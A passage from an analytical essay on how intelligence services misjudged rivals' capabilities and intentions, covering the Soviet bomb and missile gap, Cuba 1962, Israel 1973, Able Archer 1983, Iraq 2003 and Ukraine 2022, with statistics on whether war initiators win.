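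The CIA had better evidence than the surveys. From December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was making extremely pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. The plant was soon sending 30 tons a month to the Soviet Union, while the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Analysts calculated that this was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. Since that was far more than the known Soviet ore could supply, they trusted the ore figures and discounted the evidence from the calcium. But the Soviet Union was already mining usable ore in the Urals. Steury suggests that the analysts, mostly scientists, were not used to relying on reports from secret sources, while one of their colleagues blamed hubris.

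The United States learned of its mistake within weeks, because it could detect the traces of a nuclear explosion from a distance. President Truman announced the test in September. Burr, in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, says that the news probably stunned Stalin, who did not know about the detection system and had wanted to keep the test secret so that the Americans would have no reason to speed up. The CIA's director argued that the agency had not been taken by surprise, but its head of scientific intelligence called its work on the Soviet bomb an "almost total failure." Houghton notes in a dissertation on the period that the failure was more embarrassing because American intelligence had eventually been right about Germany.

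Analysts then began to overestimate the Soviet arsenal. In August 1950 a CIA memorandum credited the Soviet Union with 25 bombs ready for use against the United States. The former CIA analyst Garthoff writes in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that the Soviet Union had no stockpile of ready weapons that year. NSC 68, the paper that set the direction of American Cold War policy, drew on a similarly inflated forecast of 200 Soviet bombs by mid-1954 and treated 1954 as the year of greatest danger.

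### The bomber and missile gaps

Between 1955 and 1957 American intelligence agencies projected that the Soviet Union would build 700 to 800 heavy bombers able to reach the United States. It never had more than 150, plus about 50 used as refuelling tankers. The agencies knew little about Soviet aircraft production, so they relied on assumptions about what Soviet commanders would want. Fear of a "bomber gap" caused a public outcry. The CIA at first accepted the Air Force's projections, but by 1958 it had lowered them after studying Soviet aircraft factories with the help of U-2 spy planes.

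By then Americans were worrying about a "missile gap" instead. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) can carry a nuclear warhead from the Soviet Union to the United States, and neither country could stop one in flight. The main American judgements of Soviet missile strength were the National Intelligence Estimates, which the CIA and the other intelligence agencies agreed on, recording any dissent in footnotes. Until March 1957 the agencies expected the first usable Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was about right.

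The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. In December, the agencies brought the date forward to between mid-1958 and mid-1959 in the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957). They said the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs about a year later and 500 within two or three years. They had detected only four launches from the new test range, and two of those had carried satellites. The Joint Staff's intelligence officer objected that the other two were probably satellite trials as well, and that flight tests of a specific ICBM had not yet begun.

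The numbers 100 and 500 described Soviet industrial capacity. In a footnote to the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, from August 1958, the agencies explained that they had picked the numbers arbitrarily to measure capacity and were not predicting how many missiles the Soviet Union would have. This distinction was easily overlooked, and even Garthoff, writing decades later, treats the numbers as estimates of missiles deployed.

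Over the next year, analysts pushed back their dates. The CIA's *Recent National Intelligence Estimates on Soviet ICBM Capabilities* (1959) lists each revision with its reasons. Analysts moved the first ICBMs back to 1959 because the Soviet Union had made fewer test flights than they expected, and they lengthened the build-up to 500 from two years to three. But after hearing statements by Soviet officials, they also raised the likelihood of a limited force in 1958 from "extremely unlikely" to "unlikely." The officials' boasts therefore had a small effect, although in Fearon's model a rival learns nothing from boasts that carry no penalty for the speaker.

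Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev made many such boasts, including one that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages." Emery-Xu and colleagues think he hoped the United States would accept that it was far behind, stay out of an arms race and give way to Soviet demands.

In February 1960, U.S. intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961 (CIA, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*). They based this partly on how many missiles they thought Soviet planners would need to attack American bomber bases. That August, they acknowledged that they could not positively identify any operational launch sites or any troops training to use ICBMs (CIA, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*).

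The agencies disagreed sharply about what this lack of evidence meant. Army intelligence thought it was itself evidence, and that setting it aside led to "unrealistic over-estimation." The Air Force stressed Soviet secrecy and the large areas that nobody had photographed. It also believed Soviet leaders wanted "decisive military superiority" and would build as many missiles as that took. During a long pause in Soviet ICBM tests in 1958 and 1959, the CIA, the Army and the Navy suspected technical trouble. The Air Force concluded that the missile worked and that the Soviet Union was already deploying it.

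The Air Force had an interest in a high estimate, because it would operate most of the missiles that the United States built in reply. According to Gresham, who has written a popular history of the episode, the head of its Strategic Air Command was pressing for some 10,000 Minuteman ICBMs, about ten times as many as the country eventually built. But self-interest can't be the whole explanation, since the State Department's analysts were nearly as pessimistic, and their department had no missile program to fund.

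Although the estimates were secret, the public feared a missile gap, and John F. Kennedy made it an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In January 1961 the departing president, Dwight Eisenhower, told Congress that the bomber gap had always been "a fiction" and that the missile gap showed every sign of being one too, according to the military history website Weapons and Warfare. The matter remained unsettled even within the government. In the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), issued in June, the agencies still put the current Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers. In an annex, the CIA (1961) conceded that trends in the missile programme were "at best only dimly seen."

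Satellite photographs ended the belief in a missile gap in the summer of 1961. By September, American intelligence had good coverage of more than half of the areas where the Soviet Union was most likely to put ICBMs. Many of the suspected sites were empty. Analysts found only five confirmed or possible ICBM complexes, two of them in places they had not suspected. The CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut the estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West, had supplied some of the information.

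The true number was four, because Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a handful of their first ICBM, which was powerful but cumbersome, and wait for a better one. The new evidence did support the earlier estimate of 250 to 300 medium-range launchers, most of them within reach of Europe, so American intelligence had been about right on the threat to the country's allies.

The table shows how estimates of Soviet ICBM launchers fell. The mid-1961 figures in its second row come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

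| Date of estimate | Mid-1961: CIA or majority | Mid-1961: Air Force | Mid-1961: Army and Navy | Mid-1963: CIA or majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | about 140 | 350–450 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 | 400 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | a few | 150–300 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | 10–25 | 75–125 |

The Soviet force levelled off at 209 launchers between 1963 and 1965. The majority's figure for June 1961 had been at least 12 times too high, but its forecast of 200 to 400 for mid-1964 was about right. Most of the agencies had correctly judged that the Soviet Union was working towards several hundred launchers, but had badly overestimated how many it had in 1961. The Air Force misjudged both, and expected 1,450 launchers in 1966, a number the Soviet Union did not reach until 1971.

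### What changed after the correction

The United States expanded its strategic weapons programmes before it discovered that it had overestimated the Soviet missile force. Bird and Bird write in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that, after the Soviet successes of 1957, it started or accelerated about a dozen of these programmes at the same time. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States had 40 ICBMs when it learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had four.

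The American build-up continued anyway, to more than 1,000 ICBMs by 1965. Better information may have kept the total down, since Bird and Bird credit the new estimate with putting weapons purchases in 1962 and 1963 on a sounder basis. But satellites could only count existing launchers, not show how many more the Soviet Union planned to build. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, explained in 1967 that the Soviet Union had few missiles in 1961 but the industry to build many, and that the United States built Minuteman missiles and submarine-launched Polaris missiles to be safe because it did not know whether the Soviet Union would do so. Even in September 1961, the agencies thought that the Soviet Union might be able to add 100 or more launchers a year from about 1963.

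The correction also changed what the two governments knew about each other. Khrushchev had always known how few ICBMs he had. From September the Americans knew it too, but he could not be sure they did, so he might still have hoped to profit from the bluff. In October the deputy secretary of defense, Roswell Gilpatric, removed most of that doubt by saying in a public speech that the United States had the stronger nuclear forces. Bird and Bird note that the deception collapsed just as a crisis over Berlin was reaching its peak. This plausibly made Khrushchev more cautious there, because he could no longer expect the Americans to give way out of fear of missiles he did not have.

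Exposing the bluff also left the Soviet Union openly inferior and gave it a stronger reason to catch up. This may have contributed to Khrushchev's decision to send medium-range missiles to Cuba in 1962, and to the later build-up that took the Soviet force from 209 ICBM launchers to about 1,450. It is hard to say how much, because the Soviet Union had wanted several hundred ICBMs even before the bluff was exposed, and it could also see the American force growing to 1,000. Garthoff criticises American analysts for almost never considering that Soviet forces might be partly a response to American ones. If they were, an exaggerated estimate of Soviet forces could lead the United States to build weapons that gave the Soviet Union a reason to build up to the estimated level.

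### Errors in both directions

According to Garthoff, analysts tended to lean towards the worst plausible case because they reasoned that an underestimate could lead to defeat, while an overestimate would only waste money on extra protection. This helps explain the bomber and missile gaps, but American intelligence also made large errors the other way. During the 1950s it underestimated Soviet military spending, medium bombers and uranium production, but overestimated submarines and fighter aircraft. In the 1960s it underestimated Soviet ICBM deployments, so a president who had learned from the missile gap to discount every alarming estimate would have been wrong again within a few years. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, this underestimate was about as large as the earlier overestimate in number of launchers, but much smaller as a share of the total.

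Khrushchev's bluffing may also have made it harder for Americans to believe him when he told the truth. In January 1960 he announced that the Soviet armed forces had 3,624,000 men, about 700,000 fewer than the Americans then estimated. Some people in the CIA thought he might be right, and the agency's director ordered a new study. Garthoff writes that American intelligence had substantially overestimated Soviet manpower in the late 1950s.

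Except for the mistake about the Soviet bomb, which the bomb test itself exposed, the large mistakes lasted for years. The Allies confirmed that there was no German bomb about two years after Germany had given up on one. The bomber gap lasted about three years and the missile gap nearly four. More debate among analysts did little to correct these mistakes sooner, because the same thin evidence fitted several interpretations. New evidence ended them, such as the captured papers at Strasbourg and the photographs of empty missile sites, though even then the Air Force insisted on a figure more than ten times too high. Missile forces took years to build, so a correction after four years could still influence what governments bought, but if a capability doubled every six months, it would grow 256-fold in that time.

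## What did intelligence services get wrong before major crises?

The missile gap was mostly a mistake about how many weapons a rival had. In a crisis, governments also have to judge what a rival's leader will do next, which depends partly on what that leader believes about them. Official inquiries and declassified documents show how intelligence services made these judgments before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, a NATO exercise that may have alarmed Moscow in 1983, and the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In 2022, American intelligence foresaw Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but several friendly governments doubted the warning.

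### Cuba, 1962

In the summer of 1962 Soviet military deliveries to Cuba rose steeply, and on 29 August an American U-2 spy plane photographed eight anti-aircraft missile sites there. The American intelligence agencies approved a special estimate of the build-up on 19 September. McCone's *Telegram 78480* records their conclusions. They thought the Soviet Union mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. They also thought nuclear missiles able to reach the United States from Cuba would give the Soviet Union "considerable military advantage," but that sending them would break with Soviet practice and show a far greater willingness to take risks than Soviet leaders had shown so far. The agencies thought a submarine base was more likely.

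On 10 June 1962, Soviet leaders approved the deployment of missiles to Cuba. The United States learned of the missiles only when a U-2 photographed the sites on 14 October.

Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA office that drafted the estimate, defended its reasoning in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (Kent, 1964). On 19 September the agencies had no direct evidence of the missiles. Human observers supplied more than a thousand reports in the six months before 14 October. The CIA's inspector general later found eight that could be related to offensive weapons, and Kent thought that only two or three of those should have made analysts stop and reconsider. All of these arrived after the agencies had finished the estimate. Analysts also had a reason to discount reports from ground observers, because aerial photographs had repeatedly proved such reports wrong. A CIA (1962) review found only one trace of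 the Soviet planning, an intercepted personal message to a Russian in Cuba who had once been at a missile test range.

The analysts had no direct evidence, so they reasoned from past behaviour. Soviet leaders had been careful in earlier confrontations, and the analysts thought they must know how strongly Americans felt about Cuba and would surely not take such a risk there. Kent wrote that "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake."

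The CIA's director, John McCone, suspected from the start that there were missiles in Cuba. He reasoned that nobody would install such advanced air defences just to protect sugar-cane cutters, so they were probably there to hide something more important (Coleman, *The Missiles of November, December, January, February*, 2007). He had no better evidence than the analysts did. His memorandum of 31 October records that in September he urged the agency to describe alternative situations that might "unexpectedly confront us" as well as its best estimate. Photographs could have tested his suspicion, but no U-2 flew over western Cuba between 5 September and 14 October.

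Soviet leaders also misjudged the risk of sending missiles to Cuba. A joint study by the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, *Cuba 1962: Khrushchev's Miscalculated Risk* (1964), concluded that they had expected the venture to be fairly safe. Kent guessed that they thought American resolve was weakening because the United States had accepted setbacks at the Bay of Pigs, in Berlin and in Laos. President Kennedy warned on 13 September that offensive weapons in Cuba would raise "the gravest issues," but by then the Soviet plan was three months old and the missiles were on their way.

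American analysts correctly predicted that their own government would not tolerate Soviet missiles in Cuba, but they wrongly assumed that Khrushchev had predicted this too.

After the discovery, Washington still underestimated the Soviet forces on the island. In an article for the History Channel, Klein writes that on 20 October the CIA put the number of Soviet troops at 6,000 to 8,000. The real figure was almost 43,000, according to the National Security Archive (2013), a research group that publishes declassified documents. Khrushchev had also sent 98 nuclear warheads for short-range weapons: 80 for cruise missiles, 12 for Luna battlefield rockets and 6 bombs for light bombers. American intelligence detected none of them. It noticed the Luna launchers on 25 October but mistook the nuclear cruise missiles, some only 15 miles from the American base at Guantánamo, for ordinary coastal defences.

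Historians disagree about how much American leaders knew about Soviet tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba during the 1962 missile crisis. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, later insisted that "we never in the world believed" Khrushchev had such weapons there. Coleman shows that Kennedy and his advisers heard about the Luna launchers on 26 October, and that analysts advised officials to assume that warheads had come with them. But American leaders knew only that a few launchers might have warheads, and did not know that there were 98 warheads on the island.

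This mattered because the Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed air strikes and an invasion on 27 October. The National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis* reports that planners expected 18,500 American casualties in the first ten days, even without nuclear weapons. On 2 November the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Maxwell Taylor, told Kennedy that the invasion plans were "adequate and feasible" as long as the defenders used no battlefield nuclear weapons, and suggested that it would be "foolhardy" to use them.

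Soviet commanders in Cuba might have used their tactical nuclear weapons. General Anatoly Gribkov, one of the operation's planners, said in 1992 that they had oral permission to fire if the Americans landed. The defence minister never signed the written version, and on 27 October Moscow forbade them to fire without its orders, though they were still physically able to. The weapons could help repel an invasion, but they could not deter one while the Americans did not know about them. Disclosing them might therefore have made both sides safer, though doing so in September would have given away the whole operation.

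Soviet leaders planned to leave the warheads in Cuba after the crisis. Castro begged to keep them and pointed out that the Americans did not know they were there. Anastas Mikoyan, the Soviet envoy, decided Castro was too hard to control, and the last warheads left on 1 December.

### Israel, 1973

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in the territories Israel had captured from them in 1967. The Agranat Commission (1974), an official inquiry led by the head of Israel's Supreme Court, blamed the surprise mainly on military intelligence and its attachment to a set of assumptions known as "the conception." Analysts assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse its main airfields, and that Syria would attack only together with Egypt. Israel was therefore safe, on these assumptions, until Egypt acquired the aircraft.

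Plenty of evidence suggested that Egypt and Syria would attack Israel in October 1973. They had massed forces of unprecedented size at the front, and the Soviet Union was evacuating the families of its advisers from both countries. *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* (Keinon) reports that an intelligence officer was reprimanded for warning that Syria would attack. Israeli military intelligence explained the Syrian forces as defensive and the Egyptian ones as an exercise like earlier ones. On 5 October it still called the probability of war "low" and even "lower than low."

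At about 4:30 the next morning, after a new report, the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, concluded that the war would start at 18:00 that day, but it started at 14:00. Israel's defence depended on calling up its reserves, and Zeira had assured the army that he could always give enough warning to do so. The commission found no grounds for this assurance, but the army had relied on it so completely that it had no detailed plan for holding both fronts without the reserves. The war killed 2,688 Israeli soldiers.

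The conception, Israeli intelligence's belief that Egypt would not go to war without long-range bombers and missiles, had once been a fair account of Egyptian policy. President Anwar Sadat had sought these weapons from the Soviet Union, but in October 1972 he told his generals that they would have to fight with what they had. He planned to cross the Suez Canal, hold a strip of land beyond it and use the shock to restart diplomacy. Anti-aircraft missiles could protect the crossing, so he did not need to destroy the Israeli air force.

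Israeli leaders were right that Egypt would probably lose an all-out war, but wrong to think this would stop Sadat from starting a limited one. In terms of the bargaining model, they estimated Egypt's chance of winning reasonably well but misjudged how badly it wanted to change the existing terms.

Egypt knew what Israel believed and was careful not to change it. The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War* reports that two days before the attack, at least 93% of Egyptian officers did not know it was coming. If an Israeli spy had questioned most of them, they could have sincerely said that the preparations were only an exercise.

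The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* argues that every intelligence service needs working assumptions, that some will turn out wrong, and that the conception that misled Israel was neither dogma nor groupthink. Zeira had also been right earlier that year. When similar signs of war appeared in spring 1973, the army took expensive precautions contrary to his judgement, and no war followed. Even so, a working assumption is useful only if evidence can overturn it. The head of the research department told the commission that he had reviewed the conception from time to time, but the commission found that his evaluations had never departed from it.

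The cabinet had nothing to compare these evaluations with, because military intelligence was the only body in the country that produced them. The commission recommended removing Zeira, his deputy and the army's chief of staff, but cleared the defence minister of direct responsibility. Many Israelis thought it had let the politicians off, though Prime Minister Golda Meir resigned soon afterwards.

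### The Able Archer exercise, 1983

Analysts underestimated a rival's willingness to take a risk before the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 and the Yom Kippur War in 1973, and American analysts in the early 1980s may have underestimated how much Soviet leaders feared an American attack.

In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security service, told its officers abroad to watch for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The programme was called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack." Officers in London were to count the lighted windows in government buildings at night and look for unusual blood drives. The KGB also had a computer model that scored the Soviet Union's overall strength against that of the United States, which was fixed at 100. Soviet officials thought their country was safe with a score of at least 60, but by 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

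Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said he and his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming. They still reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them, and the reports accumulated there.

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, a yearly exercise in which its headquarters rehearsed the decision to use nuclear weapons. It came two months after Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner, and just before new American missiles that could reach Soviet territory in minutes arrived in West Germany. The National Security Archive (2013) found at least four elements of the exercise that were not routine, including new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons and an airlift of 19,000 soldiers to Europe under radio silence, although some accounts describe the exercise as too routine to alarm anyone. During the exercise the Soviet Union raised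 the readiness of its forces and suspended air traffic, according to The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare*.

American agencies played down the Soviet fear of war. In May 1984 they wrote in a special estimate that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war, and they interpreted much of the talk of war as propaganda against the new missiles. President Reagan was less sure. He wrote in his diary that year that "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat," and that he would like to explore this with them face to face.

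In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, reviewed the 1983 war scare using secret files. It concluded that Washington may have inadvertently put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger." That judgement became public only when the National Security Archive (2015) obtained the review after a 12-year effort. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reports that the board thought Soviet leaders really had come to believe the United States was seeking the superiority it would need for a successful first strike. The board also praised Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence officer in Germany who noticed the Soviet alert and advised against raising the Western alert level in response. But it called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed," because he did not know how frightened the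 Soviets might be.

Some historians doubt that Moscow was close to acting. Simon Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Soviet and East European intelligence services followed the Able Archer exercise closely and knew what it was, and that RYaN was still being built. Mark Kramer searched the records of the Politburo, the top Soviet leadership, and found no sign that its members discussed the exercise at the time. Much of the evidence for a panic comes from defectors and from interviews given years later. A military alert can also be a precaution against an attack that commanders think unlikely.

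The sceptics have the stronger case about November 1983 itself, because a government about to launch a nuclear war would probably have left some record of discussing it. But they do not show that the longer-term Soviet fear was fake, and RYaN is hard to explain without that fear. The American agencies knew that their own government was not planning a surprise attack, and seem to have found it hard to believe that anyone could seriously suspect one. Soviet leaders could not know this, and could see only the new missiles, the exercise and a falling score.

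### Iraq, 2002 to 2003

Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was much more advanced than Western intelligence had thought. The inspectors left in 1998. In September 2002, when the Bush administration was already arguing for action against Iraq, senators asked for an intelligence estimate of Iraq's weapons. The agencies wrote it in less than three weeks.

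In their October 2002 estimate, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and had chemical and biological weapons, including at least 100 tons of chemical agents and possibly 500. Little of their evidence was recent or direct. An Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, had described mobile laboratories for making germ weapons, but American intelligence officers had not been able to question him themselves. Iraq had bought high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA believed were for enriching uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy thought, correctly, that they were for artillery rockets. The State Department's analysts did not accept that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

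The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States set up to find the weapons after the invasion of March 2003, reported that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Saddam Hussein hoped to revive such programmes once sanctions ended, but he had no weapons to hand over. Shortly before the war, he surprised some of his generals by telling them that Iraq had none.

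After his capture, Saddam Hussein told an FBI interrogator in 2004 that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would respond if he kept inspectors out. He needed Washington to believe he had no banned weapons and Tehran to believe he did, and any proof he gave Washington would have reached Tehran too. When he let inspectors return in November 2002, they carried out about 700 inspections and found no stockpiles. But by then many officials in Washington took each gap in Iraq's account as a sign that it was still hiding something, as one would expect from Fearon's argument about incentives to misrepresent.

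Saddam also misread the Americans. He seems to have expected a few days of bombing, as in 1998, and to have doubted until very late that they would march on Baghdad. The journalist Steve Coll argues in *The Achilles Trap* (2024) that Saddam thought the CIA was too capable not to know that he had no weapons of mass destruction. If so, he took the accusations as a pretext and saw little point in disproving them. On this account, neither side realised that Saddam was wrong about what the United States knew.

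The US Senate's intelligence committee found in 2004 that most of the main judgements in the estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction either overstated the underlying reports or were not supported by them. A presidential commission wrote in 2005 that the intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" about these weapons. In Britain, the Chilcot inquiry reported in 2016 that the government had presented the threat "with a certainty that was not justified."

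An accurate estimate might not have prevented the Iraq war. The Bush administration had begun planning the invasion before the agencies wrote their estimate, and it had other reasons for wanting to remove Saddam. But without the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, the votes in Congress and the British parliament would have been much harder to win.

### Ukraine, 2021 to 2022

In the autumn of 2021, American and British intelligence concluded that President Vladimir Putin was preparing a full invasion of Ukraine. Commercial satellite companies published pictures of Russian troops gathering near the border, so anyone could see the buildup, but there was disagreement about its purpose.

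Unusually, the United States published much of what it knew. In early December officials described a plan for a Russian offensive by up to 175,000 troops. In January they said that Russia had sent operatives to stage an attack on its own proxies in eastern Ukraine as a pretext. In February they said that it was planning a fake video of a Ukrainian atrocity. On 18 February, six days before the invasion began, President Biden said that he was convinced Putin had decided to invade and would attack Kyiv.

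Many of those who heard the warnings doubted them. In late January President Volodymyr Zelensky complained that talk of imminent war was spreading panic and hurting Ukraine's economy. He may have privately taken the threat more seriously than he said, since he later told the *Washington Post* that warning the public in the autumn would have cost Ukraine billions of dollars a month. France and Germany had less reason to understate the threat. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion started and had to leave by road. France's most senior general, Thierry Burkhard, told *Le Monde* in March that French analysts had thought conquering Ukraine would have a monstrous cost and that Russia had other options.

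The French were right about how badly an invasion would hurt Russia. But like Kent in 1962, they wrongly assumed that a leader about to make a terrible mistake could see that it was one. Putin evidently expected a short war. Researchers at Britain's Royal United Services Institute found from captured plans that Russia had meant to defeat Ukraine in about ten days and be ready to annex it by August.

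The French government understood the difficulties of invading Ukraine better than the US government did, but it misjudged Russia's intentions. The US government was the most accurate about those intentions, partly because its analysts, like Putin, badly overestimated Russia's strength relative to Ukraine's. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly told members of Congress in early February 2022 that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. An invasion made more sense if Russia was that strong, so analysts found the evidence of a plan easier to believe. In March 2022 Scott Berrier, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told the Senate that he had doubted the Ukrainians' will to fight, and called this a bad assessment on his part.

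Overestimating Russia probably also made governments less willing to send Ukraine heavy weapons, which Russia might capture if Ukraine collapsed within days as they expected. Putin heard nothing from Washington that would have made him doubt his plan. Western officials warned him of sanctions and a long insurgency, but few told him that his army would fail to take Kyiv.

The American disclosures of intelligence about Russia's plans did not prevent the invasion of Ukraine. They may have made it harder for Russia to use its pretexts, and they probably helped Western governments agree on sanctions quickly, though we can't know how those governments would have behaved otherwise. Every government knew what the United States was claiming and knew that the others had heard it too. But the disclosures did not create common knowledge that the claims were true, because the United States could not reveal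 its sources and other governments remembered that its intelligence about Iraqi weapons had been wrong.

A warning of this kind is also unlikely to get credit. If the publicity had persuaded Putin to call off the invasion, the sceptics in Paris and Kyiv would have seemed right.

### Sorting the errors

Governments made four kinds of error in these cases. They misjudged the other side's capabilities, its intentions, or its fears and beliefs. In some cases, they or friendly governments had a correct warning and did not believe it.

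| Crisis | Capability | Intention | The rival's fears and beliefs | Correct warnings not believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | US counted under a fifth of the Soviet troops and missed 98 warheads | US thought missiles unlikely | US assumed Khrushchev foresaw its reaction | McCone's suspicion |
| Israel, 1973 | Little error about Egypt's overall strength | Israel thought an attack unlikely | Israel assumed Sadat would fight only if he could win | The reprimanded officer |
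| Able Archer, 1983 | Not the main problem | Soviet Union suspected a surprise attack | US treated Soviet fear mostly as propaganda | Disputed |
| Iraq, 2003 | US and Britain believed in weapons that did not exist | Saddam doubted that the US would invade | US gave too little weight to his fear of Iran | Energy and State Department dissents |
| Ukraine, 2022 | US and Russia overestimated Russia's army | France, Germany and others doubted an invasion | Doubters assumed Putin knew the likely cost | The American disclosures |

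Errors in the third group led to many of those in the second. The analysts who misjudged Khrushchev, Sadat and Putin had sensible views of what would happen if these leaders acted, but they assumed that the leaders shared those views and wanted what the analysts would have wanted from a conflict. Photographs can correct a count of missiles, but they rarely show what a leader expects to happen. To give leaders a shared picture of the strategic situation, research would have to cover what each government thinks the others believe, which is what governments have most reason to hide.

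Levy's *Misperception and the Causes of War* (1983) uses a similar classification but adds misjudgements of third countries, and traces the different ways an error can lead to war. A government may be overconfident, as Russia's was in 2022. It may fail to prepare or to deter, as Israel's did in 1973. Or it may strike first out of fear, which had become possible in 1983, according to the 1990 review. Correcting the error would help in all of these cases, but the government that needs the correction differs. In 1973 it was Israel's, while in 2022 the most useful person to correct was Putin.

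### How often does misjudgement come before war?

Five famous cases cannot show how common such errors are. Parliaments and presidents appoint inquiries after disasters, not after correct estimates, so even a very reliable service would leave a public record made up largely of failures. Kent claimed that American agencies had correctly predicted other governments' behaviour in hundreds of formal estimates, though he was defending his own office.

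Lindley and Schildkraut, in *Is War Rational?*, tried to avoid this by looking at all 79 large wars between states from 1815 to 1991. They could not examine what leaders had believed in so many wars, so they used the result as a proxy, since states presumably start wars to win them. They counted the decision to start a war as well calculated if the state that started it won, and took any other result as a sign of miscalculation or misperception.

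It was surprisingly hard to say who had started each war. One standard dataset names whichever state took the first military action, which makes Poland the initiator of the Second World War. Lindley and Schildkraut mainly used the state that wanted to overturn the existing situation. They then averaged the outcomes recorded in two datasets:

| Period | Wars | Initiator won | Initiator lost | Draw or other |
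|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1815–1900 | 32 | 73% | 20% | 6% |
| 1901–1991 | 47 | 43% | 37% | 20% |
| 1946–1991 (also in the row above) | 23 | 33% | 39% | 28% |
| All | 79 | 55% | 30% | 15% |

States kept starting wars at about the same rate after 1920 even though they won fewer of them. Other ways of coding the data give an overall success rate between 46% and 62%, and all show the same decline after 1900. Superior strength also became less useful. Initiators at least three times as strong as their targets won 62% of the time over the whole period, but only 42% after 1945.

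Third countries seem to have caused some of the worst surprises. Initiators won only two (22%) of the nine wars in which other states joined the defender after fighting began. The sample is very small, but the result fits Levy's view that misjudging third countries is a danger in its own right.

Lindley and Schildkraut conclude that miscalculation and misperception have come to dominate decisions to go to war. The striking decline in initiators' success rate is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because much of it comes from draws. Initiators lost outright in only 39% of the wars after 1945. A state can also start a war without expecting to win. Lindley and Schildkraut concede that Sadat may have done so in 1973, though they reply that he would surely have preferred to win. In Fearon's account of preventive war, a declining state may sensibly attack at even odds if it expects much worse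 odds later. Such states would lose half the time without having misjudged anything.

The method can also miss misjudgements, because it counts an error only when the attacker fails. Japan calculated well when it attacked Russia in 1904 and won, but the war happened largely because Russia had underestimated Japan. An earlier study of wars involving great powers, by Wang and Ray (1994), found no similar long-term decline. Initiators won 52% to 56% of those wars in each of the first three centuries after 1495, 74% in the nineteenth century and 67% in the twentieth.

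A count of wars cannot show how much misperception raises the risk of war, because it leaves out the crises that ended peacefully. *War Is in the Error Term* makes the general point that uncertainty accompanies peace as well as war. If leaders misjudge each other just as badly in crises they settle, misperception cannot explain why other crises end in war. Misperception may sometimes even prevent war. In *What Were They Thinking?*, Van Evera gives the example of a state that does not know it is in danger and so does not start a war it might otherwise have started, though he thinks misperceptions more often raise the risk of war.

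A fair comparison would also need a rule for what counts as an error. Leaders' beliefs could be judged against what later proved true or against the information available at the time, a question raised in adambrown.info's *Jervis war and misperception*, a summary of the political scientist Robert Jervis's work. The September estimate on Cuba was a serious failure by the first standard, but under the second, Kent could argue that it was a reasonable reading of thin evidence. The count of 79 wars also leaves out Cuba, the most thoroughly studied misjudgement of the Cold War, because Kennedy and Khrushchev reached a settlement.

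## Why do analysts and leaders misjudge, and can they be trained out of it?

Governments misjudge rivals partly because useful evidence is hard to pick out and easy to misread, and partly because officials have reasons to keep their views from leaders. A few minutes of training can make officials less overconfident, but it is unclear whether this would improve their judgements of a rival's secret programme. Training also does little to help when a leader receives a sound estimate and rejects it.

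### Signals and noise

Before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the American government had many of the clues it needed to foresee the attack. In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter explained that nobody put the clues together because several agencies each held only a few, and secrecy rules and slow bureaucracy kept the agencies from sharing them. The agencies also received a lot of *noise*, meaning signals that pointed elsewhere, such as towards a Japanese advance into Siberia.

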